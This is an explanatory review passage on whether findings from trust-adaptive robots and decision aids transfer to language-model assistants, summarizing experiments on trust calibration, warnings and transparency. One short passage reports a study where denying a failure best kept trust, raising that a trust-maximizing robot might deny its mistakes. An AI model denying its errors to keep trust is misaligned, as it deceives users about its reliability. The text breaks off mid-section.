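# Whether findings on trust-adaptive robots apply to language-model assistants and AI agents

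## What trust adaptation is and what it would mean for its findings to transfer

Trust adaptation is a design technique in which a machine estimates how much its user trusts it and changes its behaviour when that trust seems too high or too low. Researchers developed it on robots and simple decision aids, systems that recommend one option from a short list, sometimes with a confidence figure. Many people now use AI as assistants, which are language models they consult in conversation, or as agents, which are language-model systems that use tools to carry out many-step tasks with limited supervision. Whether the results from robots and decision aids hold for assistants and agents is an open question.

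The same person could meet several of these systems in one day. In the morning she clears a table with a robot arm, as participants did in *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2018). The arm moves towards a wine glass. She can stop it or do nothing, and seconds later the glass is either on the tray or broken. At noon she answers a science question on a screen about whether it takes three or four basic units of DNA to encode one amino acid. An AI system recommends "three" with 85% confidence, she chooses, and the screen shows the correct answer. This scene follows the interface in *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2025).

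In the evening she asks an assistant whether to leave her job for a post in another city. It replies in several paragraphs, and when she writes back with doubts, it responds to each one. She can't look up tonight whether the advice is good, and even in five years she will know only how the option she chose turned out.

### Trust, reliance and calibration

Trust is a person's belief that a system will help her reach her goal when the outcome is uncertain. Reliance is the observable act of following the system's advice or leaving a task to it. The distinction comes from *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review on which much of the later work builds. Lee and See describe a chain in which beliefs about a machine shape an attitude towards it, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour. They define trust as the attitude, while Srinivasan and Thomason call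 it a belief, but the practical difference is small.

Trust "guides, but does not completely determine, reliance", as Lee and See put it. An operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to switch it on. People also sometimes rely on a machine without trusting it. Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023), in *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems*, surveyed 96 studies and warn that people may hand work to a machine simply to lighten their own load. A system that counts how often its user accepts its advice is therefore measuring reliance, which is an imperfect indicator of trust.

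Calibrated trust matches how reliable the system is. Lee and See add another property, specificity. Trust has high functional specificity when it differs between the parts or functions of a system according to how good each one is, and high temporal specificity when it follows changes in the system's ability from moment to moment. Without functional specificity, someone may judge an assistant's average quality correctly but trust it equally on translation and tax law, although it is much better at one of them.

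Poor calibration can lead to over-reliance, which means following the system when it is wrong, or under-reliance, which means rejecting it when it is right.

| | The person follows the advice | The person rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **The advice is right** | Correct reliance | Under-reliance |
| **The advice is wrong** | Over-reliance | Correct rejection |

High trust moves a person towards the left-hand column, and whether that harms her depends on how often the advice is right. Suppose a system is right in 95 cases out of 100, and she is right in 70 when she works alone. If she always follows the system, she over-relies five times but gets 95 answers right. If she always ignores it, she never over-relies but gets only 70 right. Her high trust is accurate and helps her. If she had the same trust in a system that was right in 60 cases, she would get ten fewer answers right than she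 would alone. Srinivasan and Thomason acknowledge that high trust may be less of a problem when the AI is much more accurate than its user.

The example also shows why definitions of appropriate trust conflict. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) collects several. Some of the works it covers call trust appropriate when the person follows correct advice and declines incorrect advice, so every instance of over-reliance counts against her. The review itself calls trust appropriate when the person's belief about the system's trustworthiness matches its actual trustworthiness. By that standard, someone who expects 95 right answers and gets them trusts the system appropriately, even in the five cases where it misled her. Correcting her overall trust would not help with those five, because she would need some sign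 that a particular answer is doubtful.

### The adaptive loop

The older remedy for poor calibration is a fixed display, such as a confidence figure or reliability gauge, that every user sees all the time. The reading may change with the machine's condition, but it doesn't depend on the user. Wischnewski and colleagues call such measures static because they inform all users equally. An adaptive system also adjusts to the user.

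There are two main arguments for the change. *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* (Warmsley, Choudhary and colleagues, 2025) cites the extra work of watching a gauge as one reason research moved towards adaptive methods. *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* (Okamura and Yamada, 2020) argues that people correct their trust only when they meet new evidence, and they may meet none until they change their behaviour. For example, someone who never uses a system never sees it succeed. An interruption at the right moment can prompt the change in behaviour that produces new evidence.

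An adaptive system runs through three steps and then begins again.

1. It estimates the user's trust. It can ask for a rating after each decision, or it can infer trust from behaviour, such as how often the user steps in.
2. It compares that estimate with its own reliability on the task at hand.
3. It acts if the two are far apart. It may show a warning, offer reasons for or against its recommendation, ask the user for help, or slow the exchange down.

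*CRiDiT* (Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi, 2026) builds this loop into a language-model chatbot. The software keeps two estimates between 0 and 1, the person's trust (*H*) and the system's trustworthiness (*M*), and checks the gap, *H* − *M*, against a threshold. If *H* is 0.85, *M* is 0.60 and the threshold is 0.10, the gap of 0.25 counts as over-trust, so the software warns the user and prompts the language model to add an explanation. A gap below −0.10 would count as under-trust, and anything in between as calibrated.

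Both numbers are estimates. Ding and colleagues stress that the loop never observes the person's actual trust or the system's actual trustworthiness, and that the quality of the two estimates limits what it can achieve. In their prototype, *H* comes from the user's acceptances, rejections and ratings, while *M* depends on judgements that a human observer enters during the conversation. *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* emphasizes the machine's side of the comparison, because an unreliable cue can worsen the trust it was meant to correct. *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* (2026) points out that testing calibration directly also requires independent evidence of how well the system performs.

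Okamura and Yamada found a way to ask less of the estimates by bringing in the user's own ability. Let *a* be the probability that the system does a task correctly and *m* the probability that the person does it correctly alone. Let *t* and *s* be her estimates of those two probabilities. In their framework she over-trusts when

*t* > *s* while *m* > *a*,

that is, when she thinks the system is better than she is and it is really worse. She under-trusts when both inequalities run the other way. Her choice reveals the first half, because a person who hands over the task presumably thinks the system will do it better. The designer then needs to know only which of the two is in fact more capable. This definition also ignores harmless errors of belief. If the system is right 95% of the time, the person 70%, and she believes the system never fails, her trust is too high by the simple comparison,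 yet she makes the right choice in delegating.

Some designs have no separate comparison step. Chen and colleagues used a planning model called a trust-POMDP, in which the person's trust is a hidden quantity that the robot infers and influences. The robot chooses the actions with the best expected result for the team over time, and it raises or lowers trust as a means to that result.

### Three things that could transfer

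Findings can "transfer" in at least three senses, one of which concerns the outcome. Experimenters compare how well people perform with a system that adapts to their trust and with one that does not. The outcome transfers if people also make better decisions with an assistant that adapts to their trust than with the same assistant when it does not.

Another kind of finding concerns how trust changes. Chen and colleagues treat trust as a single number whose next value depends on its present value and on whether the robot has just succeeded or failed. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) study how trust develops when a system is confident and wrong. Such findings transfer if an assistant's failure lowers trust in a similar way and trust recovers at a similar pace.

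The method of estimating trust and then acting on the estimate can also transfer, even if the regularities change. Chen and colleagues learned their model of trust from data on one task, but they say that other models can replace it for other tasks, and they regard the overall approach as general. A designer could thus keep the loop and relearn everything inside it. The outcome depends more on the regularities. If an assistant wrongly estimates how its user's trust changes, it will step in at the wrong moments, and the benefit may vanish even though the software runs as designed.

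### How the settings differ

The most obvious difference is the range of possible answers. At the table the person can intervene or stay put, and on the science question she can pick one of two options. The assistant's reply about her job could have said almost anything, and she can adopt one piece of it, rewrite another and ignore the rest. She can hand an agent a whole task, inspect parts of it or undo the result. Lee and See conceded that reliance is often a matter of degree and that treating it as on or off is a simplification. That simplification loses little for a robot arm, but it may discard most of what matters in a long conversation.

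Open-ended questions pose a deeper problem for the four-case table, which assumes that somebody can say whether the advice was right. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, describe a hiker who asks a decision tool for the faster of two paths. The tool correctly names the shorter one, which has no trees for shelter, and the hiker is caught in a storm and injured. This case is hard to place in any of the four cells. Benk and Sokol distinguish small-world problems, where the options and possible states are known and can be listed, from large-world problems, where even the goals may be unclear. The science question is a small-world problem, and the job offer is a large-world one.

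Errors also differ in how visible they are. People can easily see that a robot has broken a glass, but a false statement in a fluent paragraph looks like the true statements around it, and a mistake an agent makes early in a long task may be hidden in a finished report that reads well. If trust falls only when people notice failures, users could keep trusting an assistant whose failures go unnoticed, however often it fails.

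Even when an error is eventually discovered, it may be too late to learn from it. Ground-truth feedback means learning, soon after a decision, what the right answer or best action was. Srinivasan and Thomason assume that both the user and the AI receive it in real time, but acknowledge that this assumption fails in most real settings. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, likewise observe that many domains may offer no timely feedback. The lack of feedback affects the AI as well as the user, since a system that never learns whether its advice worked has less evidence for estimating its own reliability.

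The robot arm at the table could not speak, so its user judged it by what it did. An assistant can also argue, reassure and flatter. Jones and colleagues note that earlier research on machine advice used restricted formats such as binary cues, and that open conversation could improve or worsen calibration, because it tells the user more about the adviser's competence but also gives the adviser more ways to persuade. Lucas, Becerik-Gerber and Roll (2024), in *Calibrating workers' trust in intelligent automated systems*, go further and argue that Lee and See's model needs revision because it described mechanical automation with no capacity for social influence or rapport. This criticism is slightly unfair, since Lee and See did discuss people's social responses to computers and even the effect of blunt or tentative phrasing, but they were not writing about machines that could answer an objection.

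The last difference is how the system's own ability changes. A simple decision aid performs one kind of task, and an experimenter can fix its accuracy in advance. Where reliability varies in the older work, the cause may be obvious, as with Okamura and Yamada's simulated drone, which inspected roads less accurately in bad weather. A language model may answer one question well and fail on a similar one without any change in tone, and its provider may replace it with a new version overnight. The user's past experience is then a poorer guide to the next answer.

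None of these differences cleanly separates robots from language models, because they depend more on the task and what the person can observe than on the kind of machine. An assistant that answers multiple-choice questions and then shows the correct answers is close to a simple decision aid. When an agent's program crashes on the first run, the user can see the failure as easily as if a robot had broken a glass.

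Despite these differences, Srinivasan and Thomason hold that the findings carry over, and that language-model assistants should estimate their users' trust and adapt to it. Benk and Sokol hold that the underlying assumptions fail, because calibrating trust requires a judge of correctness, a stable standard and a fixed decision, and large-world problems may have none of these. A position between these two keeps the method but applies it to reliance on the answer at hand instead of trust in the system overall. This position is mostly inferred from designs such as the one in *Selectively Providing Reliance Calibration Cues With Reliance Prediction* (Fukuchi and Yamada, 2023), in which software predicts whether a person will rely on the AI with and without a cue, then decides whether to show it.

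## What experiments with robots and simple decision aids found

Nearly all the experiments with robots and simple decision aids gave participants two options at each step, such as intervening or not, and most let them see the outcome soon afterwards. Some researchers built robots that could win over people who trusted them too little, while others built systems that warned people who relied on them too much.

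### Planning around low trust

Chen and colleagues' table-clearing robot is the clearest example of a planner using an estimate of trust. Their model, the trust-POMDP, is named after the partially observable Markov decision process, a standard way of choosing actions when part of the situation is hidden. The robot assigns a probability to each of seven levels of trust and updates these probabilities after every step. Planning over everything the person has seen would be extremely difficult, so the model uses trust as a summary of that history.

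The table holds three sealed water bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass. At each step the robot reaches for one object, and the person either lets it continue or picks up the object herself. The team scores points according to the result:

| | Water bottle | Fish can | Wine glass |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The robot succeeds** | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| **The robot fails** | 0 | −4 | −9 |
| **The person steps in** | 0 | 0 | 0 |

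Dropping a bottle costs nothing, but breaking the glass costs more than the eight points that a perfect run would earn.

To plan ahead, the robot needs a rule for how trust changes. If the person's trust is *θ* and the latest step has outcome *e*, her new trust comes from a normal distribution with the mean

*α*ₑ*θ* + *β*ₑ.

The two coefficients and the spread around the mean depend on the outcome. The update is linear-Gaussian because the mean is a straight-line function of present trust and the spread around it is normal. If both coefficients were 0.9 after a success with the glass, a person whose trust was 4 would move to 4.5 on average, and a person at 6 would move to 6.3.

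Chen and colleagues estimated the real coefficients from 222 people online, who watched videos of the robot, chose whether to step in, and rated their trust from 1 to 7 after each object. Trust rose after the robot succeeded and fell after it failed, with larger drops when trust had been high. When people stepped in, trust stayed level or fell slightly.

The robot also needs a rule that links trust to intervention. In the model, the person's belief *b* that the robot will succeed with a particular object is

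*b* = *S*(*γθ* + *η*),

where *S* is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and *γ* and *η* differ from object to object. The probability that she stays put is then

*P* = *S*(*b* × reward for success + (1 − *b*) × reward for failure).

For the glass, the expression in brackets is 3*b* − 9(1 − *b*), which equals zero when *b* is 0.75. Someone who thinks the robot has a 75% chance of success will therefore let it try half the time. If she thinks the chance is 90%, she lets it try 86% of the time, and if she thinks it is 50%, less than 5% of the time. With a bottle, she lets it try at least half the time, however little she trusts it. Bottles are therefore a low-risk way to build trust before the robot reaches for the glass.

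The data support this link only weakly. The researchers compared the trust-based model with a simpler one in which the person's belief about each object never changes. They used the log-likelihood, which is higher when a model assigns a higher probability to the choices people actually made. The trust-based model scored −153.37 and the simpler one −156.40. This three-point gain is small because the trust-based model also has more adjustable parameters, which usually improve the fit to the data used to set them. Chen and colleagues attribute the poor fit of both models to large differences between people.

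Tests of the whole planner gave clearer results. They compared the trust-POMDP robot with a "myopic" robot, which ignored trust and went for the most valuable object first. The myopic robot took the glass, then the can, then the bottles, while the trust-POMDP robot started with the bottles and left the glass until last. In one experiment, 201 people responded online to recorded videos, and in the other, 20 people worked with a real robot arm, ten in each condition. Participants still filled in the trust questionnaire, but the robot did not use their answers.

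Online, people who worked with the trust-aware robot stepped in 54% less often on the can and 31% less often on the glass. With the real arm in the laboratory, they never stepped in on the can and stepped in 71% less often on the glass. Teams with the trust-aware robot earned significantly more reward both online (*p* = 0.006) and in the laboratory (*p* = 0.004).

Average trust, however, did not differ significantly between the two robots, so the trust-aware robot's advantage came from reaching for the glass at a better moment. Chen and colleagues suggest that average trust was similar partly because an early success raises trust more than a late one. People intervened more with the myopic robot at the start, but when they let it continue, its early success with a risky object raised their trust a lot.

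The robot always succeeded in these experiments, so every intervention was a mistake. The experiments tested only the correction of low trust. The same planner can also lower trust by making the robot fail deliberately, but the researchers tried this only in simulation. The trust-aware robot also took the objects in a different order from the robot it was compared with. A robot that always began with the bottles might have done just as well without estimating trust, but the researchers did not test one.

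Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava (2024), in *Trust-Aware Assistance Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy*, used a tougher baseline, the best policy they could compute for a robot that ignores trust. Their simulated robot collects objects from grocery shelves. It can try to pick up an object by itself or ask its human supervisor to steer the arm. The team gets 3 points if the robot succeeds alone, 1 if it asks for help, and 0 if the supervisor interrupts an attempt. The team loses 4 points if the robot's attempt fails.

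With these payoffs, an estimate of trust could help the robot choose between trying and asking. Suppose the robot has an 80% chance of succeeding. If the supervisor is sure to let it try, an attempt is worth 3 × 0.8 − 4 × 0.2 = 1.6 points, more than the 1 point for asking. If she would interrupt half the time, an attempt is worth only 0.8 points, so the robot should ask. In the model, the chance that she interrupts depends on her trust and on whether obstacles surround the object.

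In a second experiment with human supervisors, the trust-aware policy performed better than the one that ignored trust. Mangalindan and colleagues also estimate that asking for help with a difficult object can raise trust. Their study is stronger evidence than the table-clearing experiments that estimating trust is useful, because it compared the trust-aware policy with the best policy available without a trust estimate.

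A driving study gives weaker support. In *Trust-Aware Motion Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration under Distribution Temporal Logic Specifications* (Yu, Dong and colleagues, 2023), 21 people used a simulator in which a self-driving car followed either a route planned around their trust or the shortest route. The trust-aware routes met the researchers' requirements in 85% of cases and the shortest routes in 77.5%. Average trust on a seven-point scale was 4.60 with the trust-aware routes and 4.39 with the shortest routes. The paper reports no significance test for these differences. Some of the requirements also concerned trust itself, such as at least an even chance that it would be high on arrival, which favored the trust-aware routes.

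Yu and colleagues observed that watching the car handle the same kind of incident several times did not always raise a driver's trust, and that trust was hard to rebuild after it had stayed low for a long time.

### Warning people who rely too much

Okamura and Yamada studied the opposite error. Their participants flew a simulated drone along a road. At each checkpoint, they chose whether to let the drone look for potholes automatically or to inspect the image themselves. In good weather, the automatic inspection was right 90% of the time. After six checkpoints a thunderstorm began, and its accuracy fell to 50%. Participants were told that manual inspection was right 75% of the time on average, and a gauge on the screen always showed how reliable the drone was.

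The software marked a choice of automatic inspection as over-trust whenever the participant was better at inspecting than the automatic system, which in practice meant during the storm. It showed a warning if it had also marked at least one of the participant's previous two choices. One group never received a warning. Each of the other four received a different one: a red triangle, a falling tone, a cartoon drone with expressive eyes, or the written message "This choice might not be a good idea."

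Of the 194 people who took part, 78 steered the drone away from the course and did not complete enough inspections. That left 116 for the analysis: 28 with no warning, 18 with the triangle, 22 with the tone, 29 with the message and 19 with the cartoon. Although the researchers had assigned people to groups at random, losing 40% of them is a serious weakness because the remaining groups may have differed in more than the warning they received.

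| Warning | Manual choices, good weather | Manual choices, storm | Sensitivity *d*′, storm | Accuracy, storm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 22% | 0.38 | 60% |
| Triangle | 11% | 37% | 0.52 | 62% |
| Tone | 20% | 42% | 0.61 | 65% |
| Message | 17% | 63% | 0.92 | 72% |
| Cartoon | 20% | 37% | 0.54 | 62% |

People who got no warning hardly changed their behaviour in the storm, even though the screen went dark, thunder sounded and the gauge dropped. All four warnings led to significantly more manual inspection in the storm than before it, and the written message had the largest effect. Okamura and Yamada suggest that the message worked best because the word "choice" pointed to what the person could do differently. The message group was also significantly better at telling damaged roads from sound ones (measured as sensitivity) than the group without a warning (*p* = 0.04).

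Accuracy did not differ significantly among the five groups (*p* = 0.18), probably because the experiment was small, with six checkpoints per person and fewer than 30 people in each group. During the storm, the message group was right 72% of the time and the group without a warning 60%. The difference in how often they inspected by hand can account for most of that gap. People inspecting by hand were right about 86% of the time during the storm, and the drone was right half the time. If the message group did 63% of its inspections by hand at that rate and left the rest to the drone, its expected accuracy would be 0.63 × 0.86 + 0.37 × 0.50, or 73%. The same calculation gives 58% for the group without a warning.

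Participants were never told the right answers. When they chose automatic inspection, they saw the drone's verdict beside the road image for three seconds and could judge it only by eye. The researchers left out feedback because a real drone would not have it either. Of the older experiments, this one therefore most resembles taking advice that one cannot check.

However, Okamura and Yamada set the drone's reliability themselves and designed the images so that people would do well by hand. The software therefore always had correct information, which its users lacked, about whether the drone or the person was the better inspector. The experiment is evidence that people can respond to a well-founded warning without learning the right answer, but not that a system can produce such a warning when its own reliability is uncertain. It also does not separate the effect of the warning's timing from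 the effect of its content. A standing instruction to inspect by hand in bad weather might have worked equally well, but no group received one.

Instead of warning a person to doubt it, a machine can show her more of the evidence so that she can judge for herself. In *Human Trust-based Feedback Control*, Akash, McMahon and colleagues (2020) built a decision aid that varied how much information it showed. Participants searched buildings that might contain gunmen, and a simulated robot recommended light or heavy armour before each search. With low transparency, the screen showed only the robot's report and its recommendation. Medium transparency added a sensor reading, and high transparency added seven thermal images from inside the building.

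The system tracked two hidden states, trust and workload, each either high or low. It inferred trust from whether the person agreed with the recommendation and workload from how long they took to respond. In the model that Akash and colleagues fitted to data from 196 people, someone with high trust agrees with a recommendation 97.9% of the time, and someone with low trust disagrees 99.7% of the time. "Trust" in this model is therefore almost the same as compliance, so the system could hardly have detected a person who followed advice despite doubting it.

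The researchers then tested three adaptive policies in two studies, with 100 and 97 participants. The policies gave different weights to good decisions and quick responses. Fixed high transparency led to the best decisions, while fixed low and medium transparency led to quicker responses. The adaptive policies fell between fixed low and fixed high transparency on both measures, so they did not beat the best fixed display on either. A designer could still use them to choose how much decision quality to give up for speed.

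The search times in this task suggest why the images helped so much. A search took 3 seconds in light armour and 7 in heavy armour, and meeting gunmen in light armour added 20 seconds. Half of the buildings contained gunmen, and the robot was right 70% of the time. When it recommended light armour, there was still a 30% chance of gunmen, so following the advice took 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 23 = 9 seconds on average, compared with 7 in heavy armour. A participant who saw only the recommendation should therefore have worn heavy armour even when the robot recommended light. She needed evidence about the particular building, because trusting the robot more would have increased her average time.

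This is consistent with the fitted model, in which high transparency was, in most situations, the setting most likely to move a person from high trust to low trust. Akash and colleagues interpret that shift as better calibration. Their system still had to infer each person's reaction from the same two signals, agreement and speed.

### Higher trust without better results

In another group of experiments, trust rose substantially but performance hardly changed. Bhat, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction*, also asked participants to search for gunmen with a robot's advice. Deploying an armoured robot at a site protected the searcher from injury but took about 15 seconds. People weigh health and time differently, so the same recommendation about whether to deploy it could suit one participant and annoy another.

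These experiments used a different model of trust. It treats trust as a number between 0 and 1 that follows a Beta distribution, a family of curves over that range with two parameters, *α* and *β*. Each successful recommendation adds a fixed amount to *α*, and each failure adds a fixed amount to *β*. Average trust is

*α* / (*α* + *β*).

The starting values and the two increments vary from person to person, so the model can represent both people who forgive easily and people who don't.

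Suppose that *α* and *β* both start at 5, a success adds 2 to *α* and a failure adds 5 to *β*. After five successes, average trust is 15/20, or 0.75, and one failure lowers it to 15/25, or 0.60. After twenty successes, it is 45/50, or 0.90, and one failure lowers it only to 45/55, or 0.82. In this model, a failure damages trust less after a longer run of successes. Chen and colleagues found the reverse in their table experiment, where a failure damaged trust more when trust was high. The two patterns may apply at different stages of experience, since the table held only five objects. But they give a planner opposite predictions about when a failure does the most harm, so how trust changes is unsettled even for robots.

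The Beta model also includes a rule for behaviour. If trust is *t*, and *q* is the probability that the participant would choose the recommended action on her own judgement, she follows the recommendation with probability

*t* + (1 − *t*)*q*.

With *t* at 0.6 and *q* at 0.5, that comes to 0.8. The software used this rule in reverse to infer, from the recommendations she accepted, how much she cared about health compared with time.

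Bhat, Shi and colleagues compared three versions of the adviser. The first assumed that the participant shared its priorities. The second learned the participant's priorities and used them to predict behaviour, but still based its advice on its own priorities. The third learned the participant's priorities and adopted them. The experiments therefore tested adaptation to a person's values. They cannot show whether tracking trust improved the planning, because all three versions planned with a model of the participant's trust.

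In both experiments, each student worked with all three versions of the adviser. In the first, with 30 students, the adviser started with a good estimate of what people like them usually prefer. Trust did not differ among the versions, but participants said they were less inclined to rely on the version that adopted their priorities than on the one that learned nothing. In the second experiment, with 24 students, the adviser started with no such estimate. Average trust was then 0.65 in the version that adopted their priorities, compared with 0.42 and 0.45 in the other two. Participants agreed with about 36 of that version's 40 recommendations, compared with 28 and 29 for the others.

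Neither experiment found a significant difference in objective performance, which combined the health and time remaining at the end, weighted by the priorities each participant had stated beforehand. The version that adopted those priorities scored lower on average than the others in the first experiment and higher in the second. With so few participants, the experiments could have missed a small effect, but there is no sign of a large one in the data.

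Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2024), in *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, offer an explanation for the second experiment's results. Participants usually had enough information to decide for themselves, and the version that adopted their priorities learned to recommend what they would have done anyway. They agreed with this version more, trusted it more and found the work less demanding, but they made similar choices whichever version advised them. A designer who measured only trust or acceptance would have counted this version as a clear improvement.

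A simulation in the same work shows how trust can also fall when the advice is reasonable. Bhat and colleagues paired a very cautious simulated person with an equally cautious robot, and trust still ended up low. The robot recommended protection because it was the better choice on average, but the simulated person judged each recommendation by what happened next, so the precaution looked like a waste of time whenever a site turned out to be empty. They also point out that a recommendation is easy to score when there are only two actions, because the software can compare them. With more actions, it is harder to say what counts as a success, and the trust model depends on that judgement.

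Higher trust did accompany better performance in experiments by Warmsley and colleagues, but these experiments changed a different part of the system. Sixteen engineers and scientists from one research laboratory labelled images with two automatic classifiers. Both classifiers were right 80% of the time, and both adjusted the timing of their requests for help. One had been trained to recognize its likely errors, while the other relied on the raw probability it gave to its chosen label, which is a poor guide to whether the label is right.

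In the first round, with eight people, teams reached 95% accuracy with the self-assessing classifier and 90% with the other classifier. With the self-assessing classifier, participants let 2.4 errors through per 50-image session instead of 4.8, and took over needlessly 4.1 times instead of 9.4. They also reported about 34% higher trust in it in this round and 52% higher in the next. Because both classifiers adapted, the gain came from more accurate self-assessment. The comparison does not show how either would have done against a classifier that did not adapt. All 16 participants had worked with AI before.

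### Robot studies from 2025 and 2026

Much of the newer work deals with repairing trust after a failure. *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) followed participants through construction-style tasks in which a robot succeeded, failed and then apologized with a sad face. The apology restored 44% of the lost trust when the robot was delivering materials and 38% when it was gathering information. The share of participants willing to give the robot the task again fell from 90% after one failure to 63% after two.

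The best response to a failure may depend on how much a person still trusts the robot. *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025) reports that a long explanation worked best for repairing low trust, while denying the failure worked best for keeping trust from falling. A delivery robot designed only to maximize trust might therefore deny its mistakes. The researchers planned to build an adaptive policy on their trust model and later test it with people.

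In *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026), people gave higher trust ratings to a robot that showed some awareness of its own planning failure than to one that showed none, and partial awareness raised ratings about as much as full awareness. Like the studies of apology and explanation, this one measured what people thought of the robot after it failed, so it doesn't show whether they made better decisions about when to rely on it.

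Other researchers are working on how to estimate a person's trust, which any trust-adaptive robot would need to do. *Estimating Trust in Human-Robot Collaboration through Behavioral Indicators and Explainability* (2026) describes a chemistry task that participants shared with a robot, comparing pairs of settings for its movements, such as its speed and its distance from them. Machine-learning models could predict from participants' body language which settings they trusted more. The study did not include a robot that changes its behaviour in response, which the researchers leave for later.

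Two studies from 2026 tested adaptive machines with people, though neither machine adapted to trust in quite the sense used in older work. *Trust in Autonomous Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026), an in-person pilot, compared two versions of a mobile robot that held spoken conversations. One offered help and adjusted its dialogue to what it inferred about the interaction, including the person's emotions. The other replied only when someone spoke to it. People reported more trust in the responsive version, but the researchers stress that this depends on whether the robot and person can communicate successfully. Because the robot talked, it is closer to an assistant than most machines in this literature, but the pilot did not test whether people relied on it at the right times.

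The other study concerns self-driving cars that merge into a lane. Mun, Golchoubian and colleagues (2026), in *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)*, begin from the problem that human drivers learn to exploit a car that always gives way. Earlier controllers prevented this by behaving unpredictably, which made people trust them less. The new controller estimates whether the human driver expects the car to yield, and its planner weighs two costs,

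*β* × cost of losing influence + (1 − *β*) × cost of losing trust,

where *β* here is a setting between 0 and 1. In a user study, people trusted this controller significantly more than controllers that pursued influence alone, and it performed the merging task about as well.

The study by Mun and colleagues is good evidence that a machine can keep people's trust without performing worse. However, the study tracks trust as a belief about how assertive the car is, and the planner protects that trust by keeping the car's movements predictable. A driver who expects the car to hold its position may yield without believing that it will help her reach her own goal.

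### How strong the evidence is

The best-supported findings are that visible successes usually raise trust, visible failures lower it, and people with less trust tend to step in more often. Researchers have found this with different robots and different measures of trust, although they disagree about how much a failure lowers trust and how easily trust recovers.

There is also reasonable evidence that a robot can help a team by taking low trust into account. The table-clearing planner earned more reward both online and with a real arm, and the help-seeking robot of Mangalindan and colleagues did better than a strong alternative. The evidence for correcting over-reliance is weaker. It comes mainly from the drone experiment, where a written warning changed people's behavior and improved their sensitivity, but the gain in accuracy was not statistically reliable.

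Adapting to individuals has the least support. A convincing test would compare a system that adjusts to each person's estimated trust with the same system following the best fixed rule for everyone, such as starting with easy objects or warning all users in bad weather. The help-seeking study comes closest to this. Akash and colleagues also tested fixed displays, and their adaptive policies compromised between accuracy and speed but did not beat the best fixed display on either measure.

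The experiments were also short. The drone task had a time limit of eight and a half minutes, and the driving study took about 40 minutes per person. Neither could show whether people start to ignore a warning after seeing it every day for a month. Even if all these results held for assistants, they would not show whether estimating each user's trust works better than one well-chosen rule for everyone.

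## The view that the findings carry over to language models

Srinivasan and Thomason make the most direct case for carrying trust adaptation over to language models. Few other researchers argue for this at length, but the best case combines two claims from different works. The first is that people's trust in any kind of machine changes with their experience of it, and the second is that this trust affects whether they follow the machine's next piece of advice. If both are true, a system that notices and counteracts very high or very low trust should help people wherever they take advice, including in a chat window.

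### Trust and experience

The robot experiments support the first claim, since trust usually rose after visible successes and fell after visible failures.

Trust behaves similarly in question answering. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (2023), participants judged 60 answers from a simulated AI system. The questions were based on invented facts, so nobody could know the answers or look them up. For each answer, participants saw the system's stated confidence, decided whether the system was right, bet up to 10 cents on that decision, and then learned whether it had been right. Normally the system was right 70% of the time, and its confidence was a useful guide, ranging from 45% to 85% when it was right and from 20% to 55% when it was wrong.

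Dhuliawala and colleagues showed one group five wrong answers in a row, on questions 11 to 15, from a system that reported 70% to 100% confidence in each. The system then went back to normal for the last 45 questions, but the effects lasted. This group bet an average of 5 cents, compared with 7 in the group that saw no such errors, and judged the system correctly 78% of the time instead of 89%. After the errors, the group earned 4.0 cents per question instead of 5.2. A third group, which saw five correct answers with very low confidence, reduced its bets less and earned 4.2 cents per question.

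A single confident error had no significant effect on bets. Five errors lowered bets by 1.4 cents. Seven or nine lowered them no further, although total earnings were lowest after nine. Distrust also spread from one topic to the other. When the errors were all in mathematics or all in trivia, bets on the other topic fell too, by about half as much.

These results support trust adaptation because the system was as reliable after question 15 as it had been before question 11. People who kept doubting it lost money, and a sign that it had recovered might have helped them. Bets are an imperfect measure of trust, though. Someone who was sure the system was wrong could also bet the full 10 cents, so the bets partly reflect how well people thought they could read its confidence figures. The sessions also lasted less than seven minutes on average, and Dhuliawala and colleagues suggest that longer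 gaps between uses might weaken the reaction.

Misleading confidence also harms the user's immediate decision. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues asked 184 people to solve 20 logic puzzles, first alone and then with advice from a simulated AI. Each piece of advice was labelled high, medium or low confidence. Accuracy rose by 20 percentage points when right advice was labelled high confidence and wrong advice low confidence, but by only 2 points when the labels were reversed.

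Trust also changes when people do open-ended work with language models, but the cause is less clear. In *Authorship Drift* (2026), 302 people wrote with the help of a language model. Their trust rose by about 0.11 points per turn on a seven-point scale, while their belief in their own ability fell by about as much. Trust may have risen because the model kept proving useful, or because people got used to it. When Ding and colleagues tested their chatbot, people's estimated trust mostly did not change when the system's estimated trustworthiness fell. In one session, the system's score dropped from 0.925 to 0.730 while the person's trust stayed at 0.658. Her trust later rose to 0.876, although the system's score had not changed.

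If users come to trust assistants more over time regardless of the assistants' quality, their trust needs correcting more than it would with a robot. But a designer could not then reuse a model in which every failure lowers trust.

### Trust and the next decision

Srinivasan and Thomason tested the second claim on two tasks. Laypeople answered two-choice school science questions, and doctors diagnosed computer-generated patients by choosing among four conditions. Each session had 30 problems. On each problem, participants gave a first answer, saw a simulated AI's recommendation and confidence, gave a final answer, learned the correct one, and rated their trust out of 10. In one version of the science task, the AI's confidence matched its accuracy, and in the other, the AI was overconfident. Thirty laypeople took each version, and 20 doctors did the diagnoses.

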